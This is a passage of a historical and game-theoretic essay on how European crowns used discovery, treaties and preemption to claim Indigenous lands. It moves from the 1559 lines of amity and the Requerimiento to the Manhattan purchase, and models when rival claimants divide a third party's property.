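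Neither crown accepted the other's grounds for claiming Florida, and Philip paid no compensation. Catherine's decision not to go to war had little to do with title, since France was in the middle of its own religious wars and Philip was her son-in-law. In 1568 a French captain, Dominique de Gourgues, retook the fort with the help of the local Timucua and hanged the Spaniards he captured. The French crown disowned him, and Spain kept Florida because it had a town there.

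### The lines of amity

France and Spain had tried to settle the question a few years earlier, when they negotiated the peace of Cateau-Cambrésis in 1559. Spain wanted the French to stay out of the Indies altogether, but the French would promise only to stay away from places that Spain and Portugal actually held. The two sides could not agree, so they left the Indies out of the written treaty.

According to the usual account, which Davenport follows in her collection of treaties, they also agreed verbally that force would decide matters west of the prime meridian and south of the Tropic of Cancer, and that violence there would not count as a breach of the peace in Europe. Historians call these boundaries the lines of amity. English sailors later had a saying that there was no peace beyond the line.

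The historian Garrett Mattingly argued in 1963 that the diplomats of 1559 had not agreed on any such line and that later writers had read it back into their talks. His argument is plausible because the good evidence for the line is later. In 1634 Louis XIII of France forbade his captains to attack Spanish and Portuguese ships on the European side of the Tropic of Cancer and of a meridian through the western Canaries, but left them free to attack beyond. The attack on Fort Caroline also fits poorly with an agreement in 1559. The fort was at about 30° north, so if only places both west of the meridian and south of the tropic were beyond the line, Menéndez attacked it inside the zone of peace.

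Whether or not they drew a line, the negotiators of 1559 had no common rule about title in America, since they could have written one down if they had. Their way of keeping quarrels in America from starting wars in Europe was to treat those quarrels as if they did not matter. This may have done more for peace than any doctrine of discovery, but it can't have helped people living beyond the line much.

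### London, Münster and Madrid

Spain made three treaties in the next century that show what its rivals could get it to recognise.

The Treaty of London of August 1604 ended nearly twenty years of war between England and Spain. Philip III's negotiators wanted an express ban on English voyages to the Indies, but James I's would agree only to keep out of places that Spaniards occupied. The treaty permitted trade wherever it had existed before the war, in keeping with the old treaties, and did not mention the Indies. Spain could argue that this gave the English no right to trade there, since they had no lawful trade there before the war, while the English could argue that they had never agreed to stay away. Neither crown recognised the other's title to anything in America on any ground.

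James seems to have been unsure of his own position. When the Spanish ambassador, Pedro de Zúñiga, complained in 1607 about the new colony in Virginia, James answered, by Zúñiga's account, that he had never understood Spain to have a right to the place. But he added that the colonists went at their own risk, and that he would not complain if the Spaniards caught and punished them. Philip's advisers discussed destroying Jamestown but never sent ships to do it.

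The Treaty of Münster of January 1648, in which Spain accepted Dutch independence, was much clearer. Each side would keep the towns, forts, trade and lands that it then held in the East and West Indies, in Brazil and on the coasts of Asia, Africa and America. Neither would trade at the other's forts and settlements in the West Indies. The negotiators based these terms on possession at the date of the treaty and did not mention discovery. They even counted as Dutch the places in Brazil that the Portuguese had retaken since 1641. Portugal had broken away from Spain in 1640 and took no part in the agreement, so Spain was conceding land that a third claimant held. The Portuguese drove the Dutch out of Brazil in 1654.

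England got similar terms in the Treaty of Madrid of July 1670. Spain recognised that Charles II and his heirs would own and rule for ever all the lands in America that he and his subjects then held. The most important was Jamaica, which Columbus had found for Castile in 1494 and where Spaniards had lived from 1509 until an English fleet took it in 1655. Spain gave up the island because the English now held it, even though Spain had discovered it and possessed it for about 150 years.

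Jamaica is a serious problem for Miller because the English took it by force from the Spanish, who had discovered it. He could answer that the treaties of 1648 and 1670 only confirmed titles that discovery had begun and occupancy had completed. That would explain the English title to Virginia, if one accepts Cabot's voyage as the discovery, but not the title to Jamaica.

By 1670, Spain and two of its rivals had accepted a common rule that each party kept what it held on a certain date because the others had signed. The rule did not cover land that no European yet held, where a rule of discovery would have been useful. Charles II had been careless even about land that Europeans did hold. In 1665 he had extended the grant of Carolina south to 29°, which took in St Augustine, a Spanish town for a hundred years by then.

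### The Island of Palmas award

The idea that discovery gives an inchoate title owes much of its modern authority to a case about Palmas, a tiny island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, and the Americans believed the cession included Palmas. In 1906 an American general visited the island and found a Dutch flag flying. The two governments took the dispute to Max Huber, a Swiss jurist, who decided it alone in 1928.

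The United States argued that Spain had discovered the island in the sixteenth century and had passed on its title. Huber replied, in a passage that Slattery quotes, that Spain "could not transfer more rights than she herself possessed". So he had to determine what rights Spain had possessed. Both governments agreed that he should judge a past event by the law of its own time. Miller states the same principle, which lawyers call intertemporal law. Huber added, though Miller leaves this out, that a state that has acquired a right must also maintain it as the law changes.

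Huber then found for the Netherlands on either of two assumptions about what Spain had gained by discovery. The first was that in the sixteenth century merely seeing an island made it Spain's. Huber expressly reserved judgment on whether that had ever been the law, but even if it had, Spain needed to show authority over Palmas in later centuries and had not done so. The second was that seeing the island gave Spain only an inchoate title. On the view that had prevailed at least since the nineteenth century, Spain then had to complete that title by effective occupation within a reasonable time, and it had not. The Dutch had made agreements with local rulers and had exercised authority over the island peacefully since about 1700.

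Huber therefore never decided what the law of the sixteenth century was, since the Americans lost either way. Miller nevertheless cites the award as holding that a symbolic act followed by real possession within a reasonable time gave complete title. The words he quotes come from the sentence in which Huber set out both possibilities. Huber was also writing after the partition of Africa, by which time governments insisted much more on effective occupation. His award is therefore poor evidence of what Philip II thought he owed the French in 1565, though it is good evidence of the law in 1928. The same caution applies to the Privy Council's decision of 1884, which McNeil cites for the other side.

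Huber's reading of the Treaty of Münster is more useful, because it interprets a document from the period. The Americans had argued that the treaty confirmed Spain's title by discovery. Huber found that the treaty based title on possession, and that nobody had proved Spain possessed Palmas in 1648.

### Did the rule prevent wars?

The Supreme Court's opinion of 1823, from which Miller takes his ten elements, says the nations of Europe needed a principle they could all acknowledge, to avoid conflicting settlements and war. But the English took New Netherland, the Dutch colony on the Hudson, in 1664, while the two countries were at peace. They based their claim partly on Cabot's voyage of 1497, although the Dutch had been living there for forty years. Elizabeth's diplomat had laughed at the same argument when Spain used it. A full war followed, and under the peace made at Breda in 1667 each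 side kept what it had captured, which gave England New York and the Dutch Suriname.

Treaties did restrain the crowns somewhat. In January 1671, six months after the Treaty of Madrid, Henry Morgan sacked the Spanish city of Panama. Charles II had Morgan and the governor who had commissioned him arrested and brought to England, and put the governor in the Tower of London. He would probably not have done this before the treaty. But he later knighted Morgan and sent him back to Jamaica as lieutenant governor.

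Where no treaty had settled who held what, arguments about discovery could make disputes worse. The French claimed the Ohio valley because the Ohio flows into the Mississippi, which La Salle had followed to its mouth in 1682, and in 1749 they buried lead plates along the Ohio as proof of their claim. The British relied partly on a charter in which James I had given Virginia the land from sea to sea. Miller lists both kinds of claim under contiguity. Two kings could use them to claim the same valley, and their soldiers began fighting over it in 1754.

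## What the claimants' rules meant for the inhabitants

In March 1752, before the soldiers arrived in the Ohio valley, two Delaware chiefs sent a man to Christopher Gist, who was exploring the country for a company of Virginia land investors. He asked where the Indians' land lay, since the French claimed everything on one side of the Ohio and the English everything on the other. Gist wrote in his journal that he was at a loss for an answer. He eventually replied that the Delawares were the king's people too, and could take up land and pay the king's dues as white settlers did.

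A lawyer could have given the Delawares a more comforting answer, that the kings were arguing only about which of them could deal with the Delawares, and that the winner would still have to buy the land, obtain it by treaty or fight for it. Gist's reply implied that the king already owned the land and the Delawares would have to get it from him. Scholars still disagree about whether a claim by discovery gave a king the land itself or only the right to acquire it ahead of other kings, and its meaning probably varied from place to place.

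### A rule for rivals only

In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), a case about whether Georgia's laws applied in Cherokee country, U.S. Chief Justice John Marshall gave the best-known statement of the comforting view that the claimants' rules left the inhabitants' rights intact. He wrote that the principle of discovery settled the European discoverers' rights among themselves but "could not affect the rights of those already in possession" (quoted in Watson, *The Impact of the American Doctrine of Discovery on Native Land Rights*). The discoverer got the sole right to buy the land, and the owners could refuse to sell.

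Marshall had conceded less in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the 1823 decision from which Miller takes his ten elements. He allowed the Indians "a legal as well as just claim to retain possession", but held that discovery gave "exclusive title to those who made it". Watson calls the inhabitants limited possessors under the 1823 opinion, because they may stay on land the discoverer owns, and limited owners under the 1832 opinion, because they own the land but may sell it to only one buyer. American courts mostly followed the earlier opinion. In 1955 the Supreme Court relied on it to hold that the government could end Indian title without owing compensation.

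Marshall wrote more than three centuries after the bulls, so his opinions are poor evidence of what the crowns had meant. David Wilkins, a Lumbee scholar of federal Indian law, looks instead at what the colonisers did. In *Reappraising the Doctrine of Discovery* (2023), an essay for the Doctrine of Discovery Project, he argues that if Alexander VI had given the land away, nobody would have needed to negotiate treaties for it over the next three hundred years. Native nations kept ownership until they ceded it, and discovery gave a European power only the right to buy first if they decided to sell. Wilkins also thinks that people who blame everything on the bulls concede too much, since they imply that Native nations never had any legal rights to lose.

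In *Acquiring Empire by Law*, Benton and Straumann read the papal bulls as granting a right to acquire land by conquest or cession, not as a finding that the land was empty. They reason that a pope who authorises a conquest assumes there is somebody to conquer.

This account fits much of North America, where Europeans usually bought land or got it by treaty, but it fits Spanish America less well. Wilkins writes that Vitoria's view of the Indians as true owners replaced the pope's within fifty years, after Charles V asked for Vitoria's advice. But in November 1539, some months after Vitoria lectured on the subject, Charles ordered the friars at Salamanca to stop discussing his title to the Indies. Vitoria had also argued that Spain could make war if the Indians turned away peaceful travellers or preachers.

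If conquest counts as a legitimate way to acquire land, the inhabitants keep their rights only until the one crown permitted to attack them does so. A colony's treaties with the inhabitants may show that it recognised them as owners, or only that it was too weak to fight them.

### The Requerimiento

The Spanish crown told the inhabitants what it thought the pope's grant meant for them. In 1513 the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios drafted the *Requerimiento*, or requirement, a speech for Spanish captains to read aloud before they used force. Empire and American Religion's *Requerimiento* (2026) gives the text in English.

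The captain began with the creation of the world. He said that God had put Saint Peter in charge of all mankind, including Jews, Muslims and pagans, and that a later pope had donated these islands and this mainland to the king and queen of Castile. He told the listeners that they were therefore already the monarchs' subjects, and that they could see the documents if they wished. He asked them to take whatever time they needed to think it over and then acknowledge this.

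If they agreed, they would keep their families and lands "free, without servitude", and nobody would force them to become Christians. If they refused, or maliciously delayed, the Spaniards would make war on them, enslave them and their wives and children, and take their goods. The captain told them that the resulting deaths would be their own fault. He finished by asking a notary to certify in writing that he had made the speech.

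In the part of the Requerimiento about Spain's title, Palacios Rubios mentioned only the pope's donation. The Early Caribbean Digital Archive's *What Did El Requerimiento Say?* wrongly describes this part as relying on the Treaty of Tordesillas. Palacios Rubios had good reason to leave the treaty out, because a promise from the king of Portugal could not oblige anyone in Panama to obey the king of Castile.

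Palacios Rubios used both of the older views of dominium. From Hostiensis he took the pope's authority over unbelievers' lands, which made the listeners vassals before they had heard of Castile. Innocent IV had required a grievance before a war, and the listeners' refusal supplied one, since the captain would then be punishing "vassals who do not obey". They had already lost jurisdiction over their country, and their answer determined whether they also lost their fields and their freedom.

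Most of the inhabitants had no real chance to answer Palacios Rubios's text. According to an introduction to it, Spaniards read it in Spanish, sometimes to sleeping villages and often out of earshot. Martín Fernández de Enciso, a Spanish captain, did report a reply from two chiefs of Cenú, in what is now Colombia. They told him that the pope must have been drunk to give away what was not his, and that the king must have been mad to ask for it. Enciso then took the town. He is the only source for this exchange and may have embellished it.

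The Early Caribbean Digital Archive describes the *Requerimiento* as closer to a ceremonial object than a legal document. The notary's involvement suggests it was both. His certificate was useless to the villagers, but a captain could show it to Spanish officials who asked whether he had the right to take slaves.

The Spanish grants licensed taking from the inhabitants, and the crown's own lawyers read them that way. The Portuguese bulls of 1452 and 1455 are even harder to read as rules for rivals only, because they authorized perpetual servitude.

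### One buyer instead of two

Even if a crown claimed only preemption, the exclusive right to buy from the inhabitants, they would still be worse off, because the rule excluded a rival they could otherwise have sold to.

Suppose a village will not sell a riverbank for less than 40 guilders' worth of goods. The Dutch value it at 300 guilders and the English at 250. If both can bid, the English will go up to 250, so the Dutch must pay between 250 and 300. If the two governments agree that only the Dutch may buy, the price can be anywhere between 40 and 300.

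If the parties always settle halfway between the lowest and highest possible price, the village gets 275 guilders with two buyers and 170 with one. The difference of 105 guilders goes to the Dutch, although nobody has trespassed on the village's land. A Dutch governor who can make a single offer and walk away might pay only 41. The English lose nothing by agreeing, since the Dutch would have outbid them anyway, and they can ask for the same privilege on another river. All this assumes that the villagers can safely refuse. If they can't, the price may fall below 40.

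Miller makes the same complaint in legal terms. Under the rule he describes, Native nations lost full ownership of their land the moment a European power found them, without their knowledge or consent and without payment. They were also supposed to trade and make treaties only with their discoverer, so they lost their choice of buyers and allies.

Colonial governments could reasonably argue that preemption protected Native sellers from private speculators who cheated them. When George III forbade private purchases beyond the colonies' settled areas in 1763, he cited great frauds and abuses. One honest buyer may well be better for sellers than many dishonest ones, but the government that decided whether a purchase was honest also gained from a low price.

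A claimant government could also decide not to buy the land at all. Watson describes how John Batman claimed in 1835 to have bought about 600,000 acres near what is now Melbourne from Aboriginal people, in exchange for blankets, knives, mirrors, flour and a promised yearly rent. They probably did not understand the deed, and some historians suspect that Batman's party forged their marks. The governor of New South Wales declared all such purchases void against the rights of the Crown. The Crown then treated the land as its own without buying it from the inhabitants.

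### The *Eendracht* at Plymouth

The Dutch West India Company had a practical reason to treat Native Americans as owners. Otto (2015), in *The Dutch, Munsees, and the Purchase of Manhattan Island*, explains that England and France were challenging New Netherland by claiming first discovery. The company needed a better claim. In 1625 it told the colony's director, Willem Verhulst, not to drive the Indians off by force or threats. He could persuade them to leave, pay them, or let them stay under a contract that they signed in their own manner, "since such contracts upon other occasions may be very useful to the Company".

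The Gotham Center's *Notes on the Manhattan Purchase* points out that the company authorised Verhulst to buy a site but did not require him to. His successor, Peter Minuit, bought Manhattan in 1626. No deed survives, and the main evidence is a letter reporting a price of 60 guilders. Otto puts that at three or four months' wages for a Dutch artisan, or what the company paid for 30 beaver skins. The same letter reported that furs worth 45,000 guilders had arrived from the colony.

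Preemption only partly explains the low price. The Munsees, who lived there, do not seem to have thought they were selling the island for good. Otto argues that they were allowing the Dutch to share it and making an ally. Sixty guilders was perhaps not a bad price for a share. The Munsees went on living there. When others sold part of Long Island in 1639, they reserved the right to remain, and Staten Island's people sold it several times over. The New Netherland Institute's *Occupying the Land* quotes Adriaen van der Donck, a Dutch lawyer in the colony, who wrote that among the Indians fields, streams and riversides were open to anyone from a nation they were not fighting.

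The company soon needed its contracts. Early in 1632 it recalled Minuit, and his ship, the *Eendracht*, put in at Plymouth, England, with a cargo of furs. The English seized the ship. According to a Dutch official's letter in O'Callaghan's *Documents Relative to the Colonial History of New York, Vol. I* (1856), the English said they did so because the furs came from English colonies and the company had taken land that belonged to England.

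Minuit went to London to see the Dutch ambassadors, who asked Charles I to release the ship while the two governments argued. Charles said he understood that the Dutch government had forbidden its people to trade there after his father complained, but he was not sure of the details. He said he would keep the ship until he found out what his rights were.

Captain John Mason, who had a large stake in New England, set out the English title for the king's ministers in a letter of 2 April, summarised by British History Online. He traced it to Raleigh's patent of 1584 and James I's grant of 1606. He called the Dutch "interlopers" who had come in between two English colonies and given Dutch names to places that the English had discovered. He said Virginia was about forty years old and New England about twenty-five. Jamestown was then twenty-five and Plymouth colony eleven, so he was presumably counting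 from settlements that had failed. He mentioned the Indians only because the Dutch had been speaking ill of the English to them.

The Dutch ambassadors also began with discovery. In their account, printed by O'Callaghan, they cited Henry Hudson's 1609 voyage for the Dutch, the traders who followed, the Dutch government's charter, and a fort with a garrison. The company added the argument from purchase in a statement the government sent to London in May. It maintained that the Indians were free people, subjects of neither country, who could trade with whomever they liked. It also argued that Charles could not claim land his subjects had never obtained from its rightful owners, whereas the company had acquired its land partly by alliance with them and partly by purchase.

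In their written answer to the Dutch ambassadors, the English based their claim on first discovery, occupation and royal charters. They argued that the Indians did not lawfully possess the land and so could not sell it, because they moved about and held it in common. They added that even if the Indians could sell, the Dutch had not proved that all of them had joined in the sale. Dutch settlers were welcome to stay if they became the king's subjects.

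The English objection about who had agreed to the sale was fair, and Otto's account of what the Munsees thought they were selling strengthens it. But the English, who had no agreement with anyone on Manhattan, wanted proof that every inhabitant had consented to the Dutch purchase, yet required no consent for their own claim. That spring they let the ship go while reserving the king's rights, and neither government conceded title.

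Neither side in London called a Munsee witness. The Indians' consent mattered because it was the best evidence the Dutch had against England. In 1632 the English government denied that Indians could sell land, but within a few years the English were using the same kind of evidence. In June 1633 the Dutch bought land for a trading post on the Connecticut River from the Pequots, who dominated the valley. A few months later, traders from Plymouth colony sailed past the post with a sachem, or chief, whom the Pequots had driven out. They treated him as the rightful owner and bought upriver land from him. In a 1642 paper that O'Callaghan prints, Lord Saye, an English peer with an interest in the river, told the Dutch that the English settlers there had bought their land from the natives, "the acknowledged and right owners".

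The Dutch also used Native testimony about discovery. In his *Description of the New Netherlands* (1655), van der Donck reported that old people who remembered Hudson's ship told him they hadn't known before then that people like the Dutch existed. He took this as proof that the Dutch had found the country first. Giovanni da Verrazzano had sailed into the bay for France in 1524, but few people alive in van der Donck's time could have remembered that.

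An English fleet settled the dispute in 1664. Its commander, Richard Nicolls, demanded that the town on Manhattan surrender, in a letter reproduced by the West Jersey History Project. He promised that people who submitted would keep their estates, lives and liberty, and warned that any who resisted could expect the miseries of "a war which they bring upon themselves". This is very close to the choice in the *Requerimiento*, but the Dutch could read it and negotiate. They surrendered on written terms that protected their property, including land they had bought from the Munsees, who were not a party to the terms.

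### Trading with both sides

The inhabitants could benefit from a quarrel between claimants while it lasted. In 1633 a London ship sailed up the Hudson to trade for furs near the Dutch fort at present-day Albany. The trader aboard, apparently Jacob Eelkens, who had once worked there for the Dutch, later swore that the Indians would not trade with the Dutch while he was there and "did all resorte unto him" (deposition in O'Callaghan). He was testifying that the merchants who sent the ship had lost £5,000 or more, so he may have exaggerated. But the Dutch were worried enough to stop his trade and send him back down the river, although their company had argued in London a year earlier that the Indians could trade with anyone they liked.

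The company was just as strict with its own people, and private settlers could not buy land directly from Native owners. An ordinance of July 1652 annulled several grants, including one belonging to Wouter van Twiller, a former director of the colony (New York State Archives, *Ordinance regulating the purchase of lands from indigenous peoples*).

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, did much better out of European rivalry, and for much longer. They were a league of five nations, later six, whose country south of Lake Ontario lay between the French in Canada and the English in New York. In the summer of 1701 they made peace with the French at Montreal and promised to stay neutral in wars between France and England. That summer they also gave the king of England, at Albany, a deed to a vast hunting ground around the Great Lakes. Nations allied with France had recently driven them out of much of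 it, so they gave away little that they still controlled. In the 1720s they let the French build a post at Niagara and the British build one at Oswego.

Britain and France both sent the Haudenosaunee guns, powder and cloth to keep their friendship. Apart from the Mohawks, who were closest to Albany, the Haudenosaunee lost little of their own country for about sixty years. But they could not control how Europeans used their agreements. Britain used the deed of 1701 as evidence against France, and in the 1713 Treaty of Utrecht the French accepted that the Haudenosaunee were subject to Britain. The Haudenosaunee had not signed that treaty and did not regard themselves as anyone's subjects.

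After the French surrendered Canada in 1760, Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in North America, saw no reason to keep paying for good behaviour, so he cut the gifts and restricted the supply of gunpowder. Many Senecas, the westernmost of the six nations, joined the war that broke out against the British around the Great Lakes in 1763. The war won back some of the gifts, which Amherst's successors restored after he went home that autumn. But in the 1764 peace, the Senecas had to give up a strip of land along the Niagara River.

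Britain was now the only lawful buyer. In 1768, at Fort Stanwix, the Haudenosaunee sold it a huge area south of the Ohio for a little over £10,000 in money and goods. The Haudenosaunee hardly used this land, and selling it helped steer settlers away from their own country. The Shawnees, who hunted there, had not agreed to the sale.

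## When rivals can agree to divide what a third party holds

Britain and France courted the Haudenosaunee for about sixty years and never agreed to divide Haudenosaunee country, whereas Portugal and Castile divided an ocean, including lands neither had seen, in a single treaty. Both pairs of crowns were rivals that sometimes made peace, so neither rivalry nor peace explains why the Haudenosaunee could play one crown off against the other and the people of the Caribbean could not. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, partly explains the difference.

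### A rule for two claimants

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) asked why animals so often settle contests without injury. In one of their models, each of two animals either fights until it wins or gets hurt, or threatens and then retreats if attacked. Game theorists call these strategies hawk and dove. The same model fits two crowns that want the same island.

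Suppose the island is worth 100 to either crown, and the loser of a fight suffers damage worth 160. The crowns are evenly matched, so each expects −30 from a fight, the average of gaining 100 and losing 160. If neither fights, each has an even chance of getting the island. One crown's expected results are:

| | The other crown fights | The other crown yields |
|---|---|---|
| It fights | −30 | 100 |
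| It yields | 0 | 50 |

If Portugal always yielded, Castile would fight every time and take everything. If Portugal always fought, Castile would do best to yield. When nothing tells them who should do which, each ends up fighting with some probability *p*, at which the other does equally well by fighting or yielding:

−30p + 100(1 − p) = 50(1 − p)

The solution is p = 0.625, the value of the island divided by the harm from losing a fight. The crowns fight in about 39% of their disputes, and each expects only 18.75 from an island worth 100.

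Suppose both follow a rule that whoever came first fights and the latecomer yields. If each is equally likely to be first, each expects 50. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because a latecomer who fights gets −30 instead of nothing, and a first-comer who yields gets 50 instead of 100. A rule of discovery could therefore keep the peace without a court, even if neither crown thought it just. Maynard Smith and Parker found that the opposite rule, under which the latecomer always wins, is equally stable.

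A crown that came first only one time in ten would expect 10 under the rule, which is less than it gets with no rule. It would have to come first 18.75% of the time to break even. England and France were far behind Spain in 1500, so they unsurprisingly objected to discovery and argued for possession.

Since several rules would work, the crowns also need a way to settle on one. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that parties can do this through a focal point, a solution they settle on because each expects the others to notice it. The economist Roger Myerson explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) that a retreating army may make its stand at a river because that is the one line to which it can retreat without the enemy expecting it to retreat further. In a passage that Goldstein quotes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Schelling also thought that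 a coastline made a good boundary. Everyone can see whether an army has crossed the water's edge, which is not true of a line 370 leagues out to sea.

A focal point can also come from an authority with no force of its own. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, imagines people sitting in a circle who win money only if they all write down the same name. If a stranger puts a crown on one player's head, everyone will probably write that player's name, although the crown does not change the prizes. A papal bull could have worked the same way, by showing both kings which of them would stand firm. But Myerson adds that an arbitrator's ruling settles nothing if the loser can ask for another one. A losing king could ask the pope for a new ruling, which explains why the crowns swore in 1479 and 1494 not to seek a release from Rome.

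Rivals may not need to meet to divide what a third party holds. In an interview with the American Economic Association, the economist Robert Sugden suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union may have tacitly conceded each other's spheres of influence. His examples were the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis and American inaction when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956. If he is right, an unwritten agreement between the two powers deprived the Hungarians of their best hope of help.

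### The missing player

The hawk-dove calculation does not include the islanders as players. The prize is 100 whether the island is empty or has ten thousand people on it. If the islanders can make conquest harder, the prize might fall to 70, and each crown would then expect 35 under the rule instead of 50, just as it would if rocks in the harbour lowered the prize by the same amount.

If the first-comer rule applied to everybody, the islanders would always win, so the crowns needed a further rule about whose arrival counted. Myerson shows that such a rule can also be stable. In his model, people can develop a class system in which the higher-ranked person always claims the prize and the lower-ranked person always leaves. A lower-ranked person who expects a fight does best to leave. The exception for Christian possessors in the papal bulls and English charters worked like this among the crowns,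 since each crown could tell from it whose possession to respect.

The inhabitants did not always do what the rule required. In the hawk-dove model, anyone for whom the value of the prize outweighs the harm of losing a fight should fight even a determined opponent, if the two are evenly matched. People defending their homes and freedom may well value them that highly. Whether they can keep them then depends on how strong they are and who will help them.

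### When a weak holder can tip the balance

The political scientists Ordeshook, Niou and Rose offer a way to work this out in *The Balance of Power* (1989). They define a winning coalition as one with more than half of all the states' total strength. A state is essential if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, and inessential otherwise. In their theory, an inessential state risks losing its sovereignty because nobody needs its help.

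If two claimants have strength 4 each and a holder has strength 1, the total is 9 and a winning coalition needs at least 5. Neither claimant can win alone, but either can win with the holder's help. The holder is essential in the sense that it can turn a losing side into a winning one, even though it has only a quarter of either claimant's strength.

Suppose there are three claimants with strength 3 each, and the holder still has 1. The total is 10, and a coalition needs at least 6. Any two claimants together have 6 without the holder, while one claimant plus the holder has only 4. The holder is now inessential, so adding a third rival has made it less safe, even though each rival is weaker than before.

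Another rival can also help the holder. With a fourth claimant of strength 3, the total is 13. Two claimants have 6, which is not enough, but two claimants and the holder have 7, so the holder is essential again. An even number of equal rivals can divide into two equal camps, and a weak holder can then decide between them. With an odd number, one camp is always bigger and does not need the holder. If one claimant is stronger than everyone else put together, as Britain more or less was around the Great Lakes after France surrendered Canada, no one else is essential.

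An essential holder may still lose everything, because the two claimants with strength 4 can also join forces against it. Fear of each other might stop them. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model societies in which the winners of one fight can turn on each other. Suppose the claimants have strengths 5 and 4 and the holder has 2. If the claimants destroy the holder together, the stronger can then destroy the weaker, so the weaker should refuse to join the attack. The weaker should also help the holder if the stronger attacks alone. Two equally strong claimants have less to fear from each other afterwards. A weak holder may therefore be safer between unequal rivals, provided the stronger one cannot beat the other two together.

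### Taking without a fight

The economist James Jordan built a harsher model in *Pillage and property* (2006). In what he calls a pillage game, any coalition can take the property of a less powerful one without loss or risk of failure. He looks for a stable set, a group of possible distributions of property that represents a balance of power. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth.

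Suppose two claimants have 40 each and a holder has 20. The claimants take the 20 and divide it evenly, which leaves them with 50 each. Neither can then rob the other, so the result is stable. The holder was essential by the test in *The Balance of Power*, since its 20 would have decided a fight between the claimants, but this did not help it because the claimants had no need to fight. The holder could try giving 10 to one claimant, which would then have 50 without attacking anyone. But the other claimant could take the remaining 10 unless the first was willing to stop it.

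Weak holders do better in this model when they can foresee later attacks. Suppose one power has 50 and two smaller ones have 25 each. The large power could rob either small one if it stood alone. It would then have 75 and could easily rob the other. Each small power therefore has reason to defend the other, and together they are just strong enough to succeed.

Uninvolved powers can make the taking easier by standing aside. Jordan and Obadia (2015), in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, study a version in which the larger side wins and wealth only breaks ties. The pillagers need not include even half of all the players. Two crowns could therefore rob one holder in a world of many states, as long as the others stayed out.

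### Why such bargains fail

Rival claimants often fought instead of agreeing. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war costs both of them something. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and both prefer any division that gives each more than $30 to war. If war costs both states something and the prize can be divided, some such bargain should exist.

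Rivals may fail to agree partly because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not. If both are sure they will win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. They cannot simply tell each other the truth, because each gains by seeming stronger than it is, and revealing a good plan of attack may ruin it. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan, which followed failed negotiations over Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Neither Korea nor Manchuria belonged to Russia or Japan. The failure of the negotiations did not save the Koreans, since Japan won the war, made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910.

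The other main reason is that a state may be unable to bind itself to a bargain. Suppose Castile and Portugal are dividing land that yields 100 a year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the whole land is worth 1,000 today. Portugal has a 50% chance of winning a war now but will have an 80% chance from next year on. The winner keeps all the land forever, and a war costs Castile 200.

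If Castile fights now, it expects half of 1,000, less 200, which is 300. If it waits, the most Portugal can give it this year is the full 100. Fighting next year would get Castile only 20% of 1,000, less 200, which is zero, so from then on Portugal can leave it with nothing. Castile gets at most 100 by waiting and expects 300 by fighting, so it attacks. It would not attack if it could rely on Portugal to be generous later, but nobody could make Portugal keep such a promise.

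Dividing a third party's land can cause this problem, because land supplies soldiers, taxes and harbours. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to demand more. Fearon reads the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" as a partial remedy. A state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so they had less reason to attack it before it grew stronger.

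The same arithmetic applies between one claimant and the holder. If the claimant has a 95% chance of taking land worth $100, at a cost of $3, it expects to gain $92 by attacking, so the holder can keep at most $8 by agreement. If a rival sends the holder guns, and the claimant's chance falls to 70% and its cost rises to $20, the holder can keep up to $50. Without outside help, a very weak holder has almost nothing to bargain with. Goldstein, who applies Fearon's model to a possible war between AI systems and humans, leaves out AI systems dramatically stronger than humans for a similar reason, since they would have little reason to bargain.

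### The conditions for exclusion

Put together, the models imply that claimants are most likely to divide a holder's property and leave the holder out when the following conditions are met. Each has at least one case in its favour:

1. The claimants can settle with each other for less than a war would cost. Spain and Portugal stopped fighting over the Moluccas once Portugal had bought out the Spanish claim. The islands' own rulers had no part in the contract.
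2. Each claimant can tell which of them the rule favours. In the Ohio valley, where the French and British claims overlapped, the two sides went to war. Myerson has a similar case, in which a fruit bush grows through the fence between two neighbours. Both may fight over it every day, at a loss, because each fears that giving up the bush would mean giving up the field.
3. The division does not make one claimant much stronger than the others. In 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, which alarmed Austria. Prussia arranged for all three powers to take land from Poland, which lost nearly a third of its territory.
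4. No claimant needs the holder as an ally. Portugal dropped the Canary islanders as allies once it had made peace with Castile.
5. The holder cannot make the taking cost more than it is worth. From 1598 the Mapuche of southern Chile drove the Spaniards out of their mainland towns south of the Biobío river. In 1641 Spain accepted the river as a frontier, and the Mapuche promised to oppose Spain's enemies. Here a holder got the kind of boundary that claimants usually drew only for each other.
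6. The claimants can use the property without the holder's help. After conquering the Banda Islands in 1621, the Dutch brought in enslaved workers to grow the nutmeg. In New Netherland they depended on Native hunters for furs, and generally paid for them.

Myerson argues more generally that even an absolute monarch may gain by limiting his own power, because people have no reason to invest if he always takes what their investment produces. Nothing guarantees that he will manage to limit it. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), Jordan notes that a balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient allocation, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

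The holder's position depends on which condition fails. A claimant that needs the holder's help in war or trade, or lacks the means to conquer it, has a reason to bargain with it. If the claimants only fail to agree with each other, the holder may gain some time and a choice of allies, as the Haudenosaunee did, or may have two armies on its land, as the Koreans did.

### What the models leave out

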